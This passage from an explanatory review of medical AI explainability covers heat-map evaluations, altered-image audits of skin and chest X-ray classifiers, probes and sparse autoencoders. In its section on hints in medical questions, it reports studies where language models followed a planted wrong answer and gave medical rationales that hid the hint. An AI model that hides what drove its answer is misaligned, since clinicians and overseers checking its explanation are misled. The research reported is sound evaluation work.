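Researchers more often test heat maps by checking whether they highlight the disease. Arun and colleagues treated each pixel's heat as a prediction that the pixel belonged to the abnormality and compared this with radiologists' markings. Their score, the area under the precision-recall curve, is 1 if the map ranks every abnormal pixel above every normal one. For comparison, they also scored a network trained specifically to locate the abnormality, and the average of all the markings in the training and validation data, which is the same blurry shape for every patient.

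| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heat map | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Average marking, same for everyone | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Best heat map (XRAI) | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Network trained to locate it | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Only XRAI, a method that scores whole regions of an image, matched the radiologists significantly better than the average marking did. It was also one of the methods that failed the weight test on both datasets, so its maps were among the least sensitive to what the model had learned.

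The team also trained the same kind of network twice and compared the two versions' maps on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. For collapsed lung, the maps scored between 0.18 and 0.64 depending on the method, while two networks trained to outline the collapse scored 0.98. This result is harder to interpret because two networks can reach similar accuracy by relying on different parts of the image, in which case faithful maps should differ. Still, it means that routine retraining could change the heat maps a hospital's radiologists see even if accuracy stays the same.

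In 2022 Saporta, Rajpurkar and colleagues compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists on ten chest X-ray findings. Every method did worse than the radiologists, according to Ridley in *Solving the 'black box'*. Four years later, Chapagai and colleagues used the same benchmark and counted a hit when the hottest point of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined. The hit rate was 58% for a convolutional network (the standard type for images) and 38% for a vision transformer (a newer type), compared with 89% for other radiologists asked to mark the most representative point.

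Results vary a lot with the disease. The convolutional network's maps hit an enlarged heart, which is a big target in a predictable place, 96% of the time at its home hospital. They hit thickening of the lung's lining only 5% of the time in Vietnam. For mammograms, *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites hit rates of 41% for Grad-CAM and 30% and 35% for two variants. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports 91% on 912 lung scans, so maps can sometimes locate disease well. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), which included X-rays of collapsed lungs, found that using a larger network does not reliably improve location.

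All these studies measure plausibility. When a map misses the lesion, hit rates alone can't show whether the model used the lesion and the map failed to reflect that, or the model used something else and the map showed it accurately.

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two properties in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. They trained networks to classify three types of brain tumour from 3,064 MRI slices. Half of the networks had ordinary training. The others were also trained so that flipping or cropping a slice would flip or crop its heat map in the same way. To measure faithfulness, they removed parts of each image, hottest first, and recorded how quickly the model's confidence fell. They also did the reverse, starting with an image without details and restoring the hottest parts first.

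| | Ordinary training | Added map training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Hottest point inside the tumour | 27% | 36% |
| Share of all heat inside the tumour | 11% | 18% |
| Confidence as hot pixels return (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Confidence as hot pixels disappear (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal by regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The maps moved towards the tumours, but one measure of faithfulness improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The differences were about as large as the variation between splits of the patients. Removing pixels is also an imperfect test because it creates images unlike any in the training data, which alone may lower the model's confidence.

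With ordinary training, the networks were right 94% of the time with only 11% of the heat inside the tumour. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that in this dataset a model can predict the tumour type from outside the tumour, for instance from the anatomy visible in the slice that someone chose to include. If a model does this, a map with more heat on the tumour might look better to a radiologist but describe the model less accurately.

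### Whether a heat map reveals a wrong answer

A radiologist looking at a heat map mostly wants to know whether this particular output is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether the map could help with that. They trained their two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and ran them on 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Depending on the network and the site, between 47% and 66% of the flagged findings were false alarms, so the test included many errors to detect.

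For each flag, they measured how strongly the heat was concentrated on the chest. A value of 1 means the heat is spread evenly over the whole image, including the arms and background. For the convolutional network, the typical value was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct flags and false alarms. They then used an AUROC to measure how well this value separated correct flags from false alarms, where 0.5 is no better than chance. For comparison, they ran the same test on the network's confidence, meaning how far its score was from the threshold.

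| Convolutional network | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat on the chest | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Network's own confidence | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

The heat map was a worse guide than confidence at every site, although confidence was not a very good guide itself. Adding the map to a detector based on confidence did not help, and the results rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 in AUROC at any site. In Hanoi, adding the map made the detector worse. At the NIH, maps concentrated on the chest had been slightly more likely to accompany a false alarm once confidence was taken into account, so the detector learned to treat them as a sign of one. In Hanoi they were more likely to accompany a correct flag. Two other explanation methods showed a similar change between the sites. One was a version of SHAP for images, and the other was LIME, which hides patches of an image and fits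 a simple model to the resulting changes in the score.

In Hanoi, 57% of the convolutional network's flags were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42%, while keeping only the half with the most heat on the chest reduced it to 50%.

These maps had passed the weight test, and for the convolutional network they broke down the score exactly, so unfaithfulness can't be the whole explanation. A confident false alarm happens because the network misclassifies something in the chest as disease. A faithful map will highlight that thing, so the highlighted area will fall on the chest just as it would for real disease.

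An important gap in the study is that the chest is a very large target. A radiologist would check whether the heat falls on something that resembles a lesion, but Chapagai and colleagues did not test radiologists. Results from Stanford hint that finer location matters. The convolutional network's maps hit 69% of the outlined findings that it flagged, compared with 54% of all outlined findings. But these were all real findings, so the comparison gives no information about false alarms. Experiments with clinicians are needed to find out whether heat maps improve their decisions.

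### Hints and deletions in medical questions

Tests of written rationales look for stated reasons that did not affect the answer, or for influences that the rationale leaves out. Outside medicine, researchers have also edited the reasoning itself to see whether the answer changed. In experiments on Claude models described in *Lie to Me* (2026), they cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. Tests of medical rationales are rarer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate these models, and the main medical experiment it describes is small.

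In that experiment, reported in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 multiple-choice questions from a US medical licensing exam dataset to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. The models had to list up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the case. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. If a step had been necessary, the answer should have changed.

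It changed for only about 10% of the steps. Afolabi and colleagues take this as a sign, though not proof, that many stated reasons were rationalisations. Their case is rather weak, because exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and a doctor who had relied on all five might well give the same answer after losing one. Deleting clues in combination would be a better test, and they propose it as a next step.

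They also report that deletions turned wrong answers right at a higher rate than they turned right answers wrong, which would be strange if the deleted text had mattered. But the two rates come from very different numbers of questions. ChatGPT-5 answered 92 correctly and 8 incorrectly, so its rate of corrected answers depends on those 8. A small disturbance is also more likely to change a model's answer on questions it gets wrong. Across all the deletions, accuracy fell by one to five percentage points for each of the three models.

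The experiment with hints is more convincing. The researchers added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the wrong answer in the hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | 65 | 69 | 74 |
| Mentioned the hint in its explanation | Almost never | 51% | Almost never |

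Here the researchers added only the hint, so they know it changed the answers. In most cases ChatGPT-5 and Gemini Pro 2.5 gave a medical argument for the wrong option without mentioning the hint. Anyone checking the explanation would have found medical reasons for the answer, but not the hint that decided it. Claude 4.1 Opus mentioned the hint about half the time, but followed it as readily as the other two models.

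Patient records rarely state the answer outright, and models trained to follow instructions may give such a statement special weight. A referral letter that names a suspected diagnosis could have a similar effect, but Afolabi and colleagues did not test one. The software they used to find mentions of the hint could have missed subtle ones, although its results matched human judgments in spot checks. A weaker cue had almost no effect. When the correct answer to all three worked examples was option B, the models wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of new questions. The three models date from 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to newer ones.

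Afolabi and colleagues also describe two related studies from 2025. In MedOmni-45°, Ji and colleagues added seven kinds of hint to medical questions and found no model that was highly accurate, resisted the hints and acknowledged them. Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", and every model's accuracy dropped substantially. This suggests the models had partly been matching familiar patterns, whatever reasoning they wrote.

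### What these explanations can be used for

Heat maps can expose gross errors. If the hottest area is a text label in the corner of an X-ray, something is clearly wrong with the model or the image. Clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps for *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray model, and noticed the influence of visible artefacts in 9. The model had classified all 100 X-rays correctly, so accuracy figures would not have revealed those 9 cases. For the same reason, the review cannot show whether heat maps look different when the model is wrong.

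This check misses most errors when used as an alarm for individual patients. Heat in an absurd place is a good reason to investigate an output, though an output shouldn't be trusted just because the heat is in a sensible place. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, about half or more of the convolutional network's flags were false, but fewer than 3% of its flags had heat less concentrated on the chest than if it had been spread evenly over the image. The vision transformer's Grad-CAM maps fell below that threshold for 21% to 51% of flags, depending on the site, which would be far too many alarms to investigate.

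Developers and hospital AI teams can learn more from heat maps by looking at many of them together. At Stanford, the convolutional network's maps were less concentrated on the chest for five of six findings than they had been at the NIH. A change like this can alert a team that the images differ from those in training, but it doesn't show that the model has got worse. In Hanoi, the maps became less concentrated for four of ten findings, yet the model ranked patients better overall than it had at the NIH.

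Different methods can also disagree about the same image, with one highlighting a mass and another the edge of the picture. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns clinicians against choosing the result that matches their impression. It recommends reporting a large disagreement to the vendor or the hospital's informatics team and relying on independent judgement in the meantime. If a radiologist only wants to know where the abnormality is, Arun and colleagues recommend a network trained to locate it.

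Feature scores are useful for catching bad inputs. If a temperature of 98.6 contributes most of a patient's risk score, someone has probably entered Fahrenheit in a Celsius field. Feature scores can also show that a model depends on something a doctor has already done, such as ordering antibiotics. A clinician can check each fact in a written rationale against the record. If the rationale mentions a fever and the chart shows none, she has found an error, whether or not the fever affected the model's answer. This check won't reveal influences that the rationale leaves out.

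## Audits that alter the input to find what a model relies on

Researchers can test image models by changing one thing in the input and seeing whether the output changes, much as Afolabi and colleagues tested language models with misleading hints. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes such a test of a skin cancer classifier approved for use in Europe. Investigators compared the classifier's outputs before and after someone marked the skin with purple ink, as surgeons often do. Without needing to look inside the classifier, they found that it relied partly on the ink.

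Looking for patterns in a model's outputs without altering the inputs is less reliable, as Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*. Suppose a model detects pneumonia from cloudy areas in the lungs, as it should, and an auditor tests it at a hospital where most pneumonia patients' X-rays also have a marker in the corner. X-rays with the marker will get higher scores, so the auditor may conclude that the model uses the marker as a shortcut, although removing it would not change the scores. Janizek and colleagues reproduced this problem with artificial images of simple shapes, reversing a feature's link to the correct answer between the training and audit images. A method based on correlation then got the direction of the feature's effect right only 18% of the time.

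### Shortcuts in chest X-ray models

Some of the best-known evidence of shortcuts came from testing models at new hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the NIH. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones. A network trained on both reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone.

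The combined figure is higher because, in most pairs of one sick and one healthy patient in the combined set, the sick patient was at Mount Sinai and the healthy one at the NIH, so recognising the hospital was enough to rank them correctly. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. Another network correctly identified 99.95% of NIH X-rays. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right were a strong clue, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

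Zech and colleagues then changed only how the pneumonia cases in the training data were divided between the two hospitals, keeping the number of patients and the overall rate of pneumonia the same. They tested each network on new patients from the same hospitals and on patients from Indiana.

| Pneumonia in the training data | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
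| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 0.1% at Mount Sinai, 9.9% at the NIH | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network appeared to perform on home data, but this advantage disappeared in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because they include only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the gaps between home and Indiana in the two uneven versions are large enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance.

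In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained models to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems. Models trained on data from a single region also did badly elsewhere, although the team had expected such data to contain fewer shortcuts. According to DeGrave, groups that developed COVID-19 models had each published only one to three heat maps in their evaluations.

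External validation can expose shortcuts like these only if they stop working at the new hospital. Auditors have to alter the images to find shortcuts that work everywhere. For example, chest drains are a clue to collapsed lungs at every hospital, and very sick patients everywhere tend to get X-rays from portable scanners. Zech and colleagues warn that a model relying on such signs could do well at many hospitals and still be of little use to a doctor who hasn't made the diagnosis yet.

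### How the dermatology audit worked

Drawing on skin tests one suspected shortcut at a time. In 2023 DeGrave, Cai and colleagues described a way to search for shortcuts that nobody has suspected, first in the preprint *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* and then in a journal article, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*. They audited five classifiers on the task of telling melanoma from harmless look-alikes such as moles:

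- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a famous academic model
- ModelDerm 2018, whose later version received approval in Europe
- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, two phone apps
- SIIM-ISIC, a smaller version of the winner of a 2020 competition

They used two kinds of photo: dermoscopic ones, which dermatologists take through a magnifying instrument, and clinical ones from an ordinary camera.

For each classifier and kind of photo, the team trained a generator, a network that takes a photo and a target score and produces an altered photo. The classifier stayed fixed during this training. The generator learned to minimise a total error with three parts:

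error = E(realism) + 3 × E(similarity) + E(target)

The realism error is large when another network, the discriminator, can tell the altered photo from a real one. The similarity error is large when the generator can't recover the original photo from the altered one. The target error is large when the classifier's score for the altered photo is far from the target. The team chose the weight of 3 by eye. With the weight of 100 used in earlier work, people could hardly see a difference between the altered photos and the originals.

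The generator then made two versions of each photo, a "benign" one with a target score of 0.05 and a "malignant" one with a target of 0.95. Comparing the two versions with each other, rather than with the original, reduces the risk of mistaking a general distortion by the generator for something the classifier uses.

The team discarded any pair whose two versions did not fall on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold, and the dermatologists rejected images with visible artefacts. A photo stayed in the audit only if its pairs passed for all five classifiers, which left 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical photos, with 960 pairs across the five classifiers. This rule made the classifiers comparable but limited the audit to photos for which every generator produced an acceptable pair.

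Two dermatologists examined the pairs independently. The software shuffled the pairs and the left-right order, so they didn't know which classifier a pair came from or which version was "malignant". For each pair, they first chose the image that looked more like melanoma, then recorded every difference they saw. They described the differences in their own words for the first 100 pairs. The team grouped these descriptions into a list for the remaining pairs, which the dermatologists could still add to. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the whole set would take each dermatologist roughly 24 hours.

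Finally, the team counted how often each difference appeared for each classifier. They linked an attribute to malignancy if it was stronger in the malignant version at least twice as often as in the benign one, and linked attributes to benignity by the reverse rule.

### What the skin classifiers relied on

A darker lesion was the most common difference for every classifier and both kinds of photo, appearing in more than half of the pairs. Dermatologists also associate darker lesions with melanoma. Several other differences were in the surrounding skin, where dermatologists have little reason to look for melanoma.

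| Difference between the versions | Effect on the classifiers | Established sign of melanoma? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant, except ModelDerm on dermoscopic photos | Yes |
| Atypical pigment network | More malignant for DeepDerm, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection | Yes |
| More prominent skin grooves around the lesion | More benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | No |
| Hair around the lesion (dermoscopic photos) | Usually more benign | No |
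| Pinker background | Depends on the classifier | No |
| Darker background skin (clinical photos) | More malignant | No |

ModelDerm's developers had not trained it on dermoscopic photos, which helps explain why it was an exception. The pinker background often covered the whole image evenly, which suggests lighting or the camera's colour balance rather than inflamed skin. This background was most common for SIIM-ISIC, at 42% of pairs.

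These percentages depend partly on how many photos an attribute applies to, how easily the generator can change it and whether the dermatologists notice it, so they don't measure how strongly a classifier relies on that attribute. The two dermatologists usually agreed on an attribute's direction, but not on how often it appeared.

The team therefore tested colour separately, without a generator. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic photos by a fixed amount and ran the classifiers again. DeepDerm scored pinker photos as more benign and Scanoma scored them as more malignant, which matched the results from the altered pairs. The largest average change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is the most convincing result in the audit, because the team changed only colour and did not need anyone to interpret the images. They couldn't do the same for most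 other attributes, because no tool could reliably add an atypical pigment network, for example, without changing anything else.

DeGrave and colleagues also measured the five classifiers' accuracy on 282 photos from Stanford that none had been trained on, and judged the performance of all five unsatisfactory. The colour findings may help explain this, but so may the photos themselves, which included more varied skin tones, rarer conditions and lesions that had been worrying enough to biopsy. Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists about which version of an image looked more malignant, but other classifiers were more accurate, so a model that judges images as doctors do is not necessarily better.

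### StylEx and attributes nobody expected

Google researchers took a similar approach with a generator called StylEx, which changes one learned attribute at a time. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes its use on eight prediction tasks with photos of the eye, photos of the retina and chest X-rays. Software ranks the attributes by how much they change the classifier's output, and a panel that includes clinicians and social scientists then interprets them.

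The researchers first tested StylEx on tasks for which they already knew some of the right attributes. It found the spoke-shaped clouding of a cataract, widened retinal veins in smokers and an enlarged left side of the heart in abnormal X-rays. The method can therefore find real signs, but these results don't measure how many it misses.

In another task, a model estimated haemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen in the blood) from photos of the eye, and thicker eyeliner lowered its estimate. Women wear more make-up than men and tend to have lower haemoglobin. Eyeliner therefore helps predict haemoglobin in this dataset, but it would not help distinguish a woman with anaemia from a healthy woman who wears the same make-up.

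A model that predicted patients' race from chest X-rays responded to the position of the collarbones. The collarbones also appear in a different position when technicians take an X-ray from the front, as they do for patients in bed, and the share of such X-rays differed by race in this dataset. Paler eyelid edges raised another model's estimate of long-term blood sugar. This finding may be medically useful, because earlier research had linked a disease of the eyelid's glands to diabetes.

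Lang and Cole-Lewis stress that their method suggests hypotheses and does not establish causes. When an edit changes the model's output, something in the edited image must have caused the change. But the panel may misidentify it, and even a correctly identified attribute may have no causal link to the disease.

### Audits of newer models

Newer chest X-ray models check for many conditions at once, so they may take another shortcut by using signs of one disease as evidence of another. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RoentMod* by using an image generator to add a single condition to normal X-rays. All four models they ran on the edited images changed their scores for conditions the team had not added. Even in Ark+, the least affected model, adding a lung mass raised the scores for every other condition by 20 to 58 percentile points.

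Some of these increases were probably correct. Two radiologists reviewed 800 of the altered X-rays and found that the generator often enlarged the heart without being instructed to. This happened in 35–50% of images for most conditions and in 92% of those with added fluid in the lungs. A model that then gave a higher score for an enlarged heart was responding to what the image showed. The radiologists rated 93% of the images as realistic, but they were given no real X-rays for comparison.

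Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, did the opposite and removed disease. They tested nine current commercial models that answer questions about images. Software erased 219 lesions, including polyps and tumours, and filled the gaps with plausible tissue. Because a model might react to the editing itself, the researchers also made a control version of each image, with the same edit in the same shape somewhere else and the lesion left intact. They asked a yes-or-no question about each version and calculated:

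evidence sensitivity gap = share of erased images where the model denies the lesion − share of control images where it denies the lesion

A model that reported no lesion in 60% of images with the lesion erased and 10% of control images would score 0.5. A model that always gives the same answer would score 0, as would one that reacts only to signs of editing.

| Model | Correct when the lesion was present | Still reported it after erasure | Gap |
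|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 41% | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86% | 54% | 0.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 59% | 0.31 |

These three models have similar ordinary accuracy, but their results differ when the lesion is erased. None of the nine models reported a finding on a blank grey image, so they weren't answering from the question alone. Something else in the image led them to say yes after the lesion was erased.

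The edits did not always remove the lesion. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist, who didn't know which images had been edited, reviewed 36 of the erased images and still saw the finding in 16. On the 20 they judged clear, the nine models reported the finding 43% of the time on average. That supports the main result, but the sample is small and only one specialist judged each image. In addition, about half of the questions asked only whether there was "an abnormality", so a yes could be correct if the patient had another one. When the question named the finding, the models still reported it on 38% to 53% of erased images.

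### How the audits themselves can go wrong

A generator learns patterns from its own training images, and an auditor can mistake these for patterns the classifier uses. To demonstrate this, DeGrave's team trained a classifier on photos without red dots, so it had no reason to rely on them. They then trained a generator on photos in which they had added a red dot to every melanoma. With the original version of the method, the generator changed the dot along with the lesion, which could have led an auditor to conclude wrongly that the classifier relied on the dot.

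The discriminator caused the problem by comparing each altered photo with real photos that had the target score, which rewarded the generator for copying anything those photos had in common. After the team made it compare altered photos with real photos of every kind, the dot no longer changed. It is often hard to tell whether a change reflects the classifier or the generator, so *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) proposes building the altered image from the classifier's own evidence, without a generator.

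Generators can also change several things at once. In the clinical skin photos, the darker background could have represented darker skin or dimmer light. Either would be worrying for patients with dark skin, but the remedies are different. The team tried to separate the two possibilities by changing the photos' brightness in three ways, but the results varied with the method. Three ways of changing the colour balance gave similar results.

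These audits can miss shortcuts, so finding none is much weaker evidence than finding one. Dermatologists can report only what they can see and describe, and images may contain useful patterns that no expert would notice. For example, models can predict a patient's sex from a photo of the retina, which eye doctors find very hard. The generators that alter the images may also rarely make some changes, such as altering a lesion's size.

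An attribute that looks spurious may also carry real information. Brown spots on the surrounding skin affected several of the classifiers, although no melanoma guideline lists them. The spots can be a sign of sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma, and DeGrave cites evidence that sun-damaged skin surrounds melanomas more often than harmless moles. A classifier made to ignore the spots might therefore be less accurate. Hair and skin grooves may similarly indicate where on the body the lesion is. Auditors need medical judgement to decide which of these to remove, as Caruana's team did with asthma. A pink tint from a camera setting is an easier decision, since it carries no information about the patient.

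### Turning a finding into a check

Once an audit finds that a classifier depends on colour balance, a clinic can test for that dependence without a generator. It could run the classifier twice on photos of its own patients with known diagnoses, first with the original colours and then with the colour balance corrected. It should first count how many patients' scores cross the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a fall of 0.17 would lower a score from 0.60 to 0.43 and change the output from a warning to reassurance. The clinic should then compare sensitivity and specificity between the two runs, because some of the changed outputs may have become correct. If the corrected photos give better results, the clinic can correct every photo before running the classifier.

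Even simpler checks can catch the X-ray shortcuts. A hospital group can calculate the AUROC separately for each hospital, which would have exposed the inflated 0.931 in the pneumonia study. For a model that detects collapsed lungs, the group can measure sensitivity only in patients who don't yet have a chest drain.

Developers can also try to remove a shortcut by training on altered images. Cooke and colleagues did this with their edited X-rays, and accuracy improved for five of six conditions at outside hospitals. But each edited X-ray had only one added condition, and the retrained model tended to underestimate a second condition when one was already present. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) recommends auditing the retrained model with a different generator, because the model may have learned only to handle the first generator's edits.

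Even testing with a different generator may not be enough. Gurram and colleagues trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on images with erased lesions, and it then reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions in their main test. It also did well with editing tools not used in its training. But it did no better than the starting model on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy images, with a gap of 0.24. Each pair came from the same patient, with a polyp in one image and none in the other. After the team added ordinary colonoscopy images and chest X-rays to the training, the gap rose to 0.61 on unedited pairs from a hospital that had supplied no training data. A developer who has used altered images to fix a shortcut therefore still needs to test the model on real ones.

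## Studies of the model's internal representations

An audit with altered images can show that a classifier relies on purple ink, but not where in the network the ink matters or what else the network has learned. Researchers who have a model's weights can also record its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They can search these numbers for medical information, or change them and see whether the model's answer changes. Changing them gives stronger evidence of what the model relies on, because a network can contain information that doesn't affect its answers.

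### Reading activations with a probe

A language model splits a message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers and updates that list layer by layer. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these lists. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, trained probes to recognise patient messages that describe a hazard. They used Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model with 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per token. For each message, they averaged the numbers over all its tokens to get a single list **h**, and fitted

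P(hazard) = σ(**w** · **h** + b)

where **w** holds one weight for each of the 3,584 numbers, b is a constant and σ turns the sum into a probability. Qwen itself does not change during this training. The team always tested the probe on cases it had not been trained on.

A doctor wrote 200 of the 400 cases, and the other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes. Three physicians labelled every case and found 144 hazards, from drug interactions to obstetric emergencies. When the researchers asked Qwen itself to assess the cases, it caught 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and wrongly flagged 40 of the 256 benign cases. The best probe, at layer 23, reached an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues subtract 45% from 98% and report a 53-point "knowledge-action gap" between what Qwen represents and what it does.

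Subtracting sensitivity from AUROC has no clear meaning, because AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, while sensitivity is measured at just one. A classifier with an AUROC of 0.98 would catch only 45% of hazards at a high enough threshold.

In a fairer comparison, the probe still does better than Qwen, but by less. The probe was right about 96% of the time, making roughly 15 errors in 400 cases, so it must have caught at least 129 of the 144 hazards (90%). Qwen's 45% is probably too low. The scoring software counted a hazard as caught only if Qwen's answer contained a phrase such as "call your doctor", so it missed answers that advised staff to contact the patient's healthcare provider. With a better list of phrases, Qwen's score rose to 105 hazards (73%). The probe also had the advantage of training on the physicians' hazard labels, while Qwen had only a general instruction.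 Privacy accounted for 21 of the hazards, and Qwen could have handled these sensibly without using any phrase on the original list.

The probe may also have succeeded partly by detecting where the cases came from. Of the 144 hazards, 132 came from the doctor's vignettes, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real messages. A classifier that labelled every vignette a hazard and every real message benign would catch 92% of hazards and clear 73% of benign cases, for an AUROC of 0.83. The hospital was a similar shortcut in the pneumonia data that Zech and colleagues studied.

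The source of the cases can't fully explain the probe's accuracy, because classifying by source alone would get 80 cases wrong, whereas the probe got about 15 wrong. But a probe at the first layer already reached an AUROC of 0.96, and at that point Qwen has done little more than look up the words, so an ordinary classifier trained on the words might have done nearly as well without Qwen's activations. Basu and colleagues did not test one, and they report the probe's results only for both sources together.

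*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) measures a gap that is easier to interpret, because it is between two parts of the model's own text. In 3.1% to 9.1% of questions about cancer care, depending on the model, the written reasoning named the correct next step but the final decision did not follow it. The model with the smallest gap committed to a decision more readily, but often to the wrong one, and was not the most reliable.

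### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe can find only what someone has labelled, whereas a sparse autoencoder is trained to find recurring patterns in a model's activations without using labels, and people then try to name the patterns. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of MedCLIP, a model that matches chest X-rays with radiology reports.

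MedCLIP represents each X-ray as 512 numbers. It is unlikely that any one of them stands for an enlarged heart, say, because networks seem to represent more concepts than they have numbers and to spread each concept over many of them. The autoencoder rewrites the 512 numbers, **x**, as a list **z** of 8,192 features, nearly all of them zero. It then tries to rebuild the original numbers from that list:

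**z** = ReLU(W_enc(**x** − **b**_pre) + **b**_enc)

**x̂** = W_dec **z** + **b**_pre

loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ‖**z**‖₁

The first line is the encoder, which produces the sparse code **z**. W_enc is a table of weights, the two **b** terms are constants, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second line is the decoder, where each active feature adds its own fixed pattern of 512 numbers, multiplied by the feature's strength. If only two features are active, with strengths of 3 and 1, the decoder adds together three times the first pattern, the second pattern and the constant.

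Training reduces the loss, which is the squared error of the rebuilt numbers plus a penalty on the strengths. In the example, the penalty is λ × 4. A feature therefore stays active only if it reduces the squared error by more than it adds to the penalty. Nothing in the formula refers to medicine, so a feature can just as easily represent a type of scanner as a disease. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the strongest features.

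For MedCLIP, a typical X-ray activated about 16 of the 8,192 features, which together reproduced 98% of the variation in the original numbers. About 30% of the features never became active.

An autoencoder can reconstruct a model's internal representations well without learning meaningful features. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, 2026) trained autoencoders on two image models, BiomedParse and DINOv3, using 909,873 slices from CT and MRI scans. As a control, they also trained autoencoders on a network with random weights. The control autoencoders reproduced up to 92% of the variation, as much as some of the autoencoders for the trained models did. But when the researchers used the features to identify the anatomy in each slice, the control's AUROC was at most 0.65, compared with about 0.82 and 0.85 for the trained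 models.

### Naming the features

Researchers usually have another AI model name the features, because there are thousands of them. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) examines MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that writes the findings section of chest X-ray reports. For each feature, the researchers gave GPT-4o 50 text examples, some that strongly activated the feature and some that did not, and asked it to describe the difference. They tested each description by having a language model use it to predict which of 200 new examples would activate the feature.

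| | MAIRA-2 | MedCLIP | BiomedParse and DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the autoencoder | 16,384 | 8,192 | 8,192 each |
| Named by | GPT-4o, from text | MedGemma, from X-rays | MedGemma, from slices and scan details |
| Test of the name | Predict which new examples activate the feature | Pick out the X-rays that activate the feature | Choose the right name from five |
| Result | 288 features scored above 0.75 | 21 different names were over 70% accurate | 70 and 83 of 100 names chosen correctly |

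The scores for MAIRA-2's features are F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted activations that were correct with the share of real activations that were predicted. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives about 0.5. Only 1.8% of features scored above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5. The best names were specific, such as the placement or removal of chest tubes (0.96), a twisted or calcified aorta (0.89) and the use of the word "however" (0.93). Poor names tended to be vague, and GPT-4o described 17 features the same way, as a comparison of current and earlier images.

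This doesn't mean almost half of MAIRA-2's features are meaningless. Bouzid and colleagues did not show GPT-4o any images, because they doubted it could read X-rays reliably. A feature that responds to the texture of the lung would be very hard to name from text alone.

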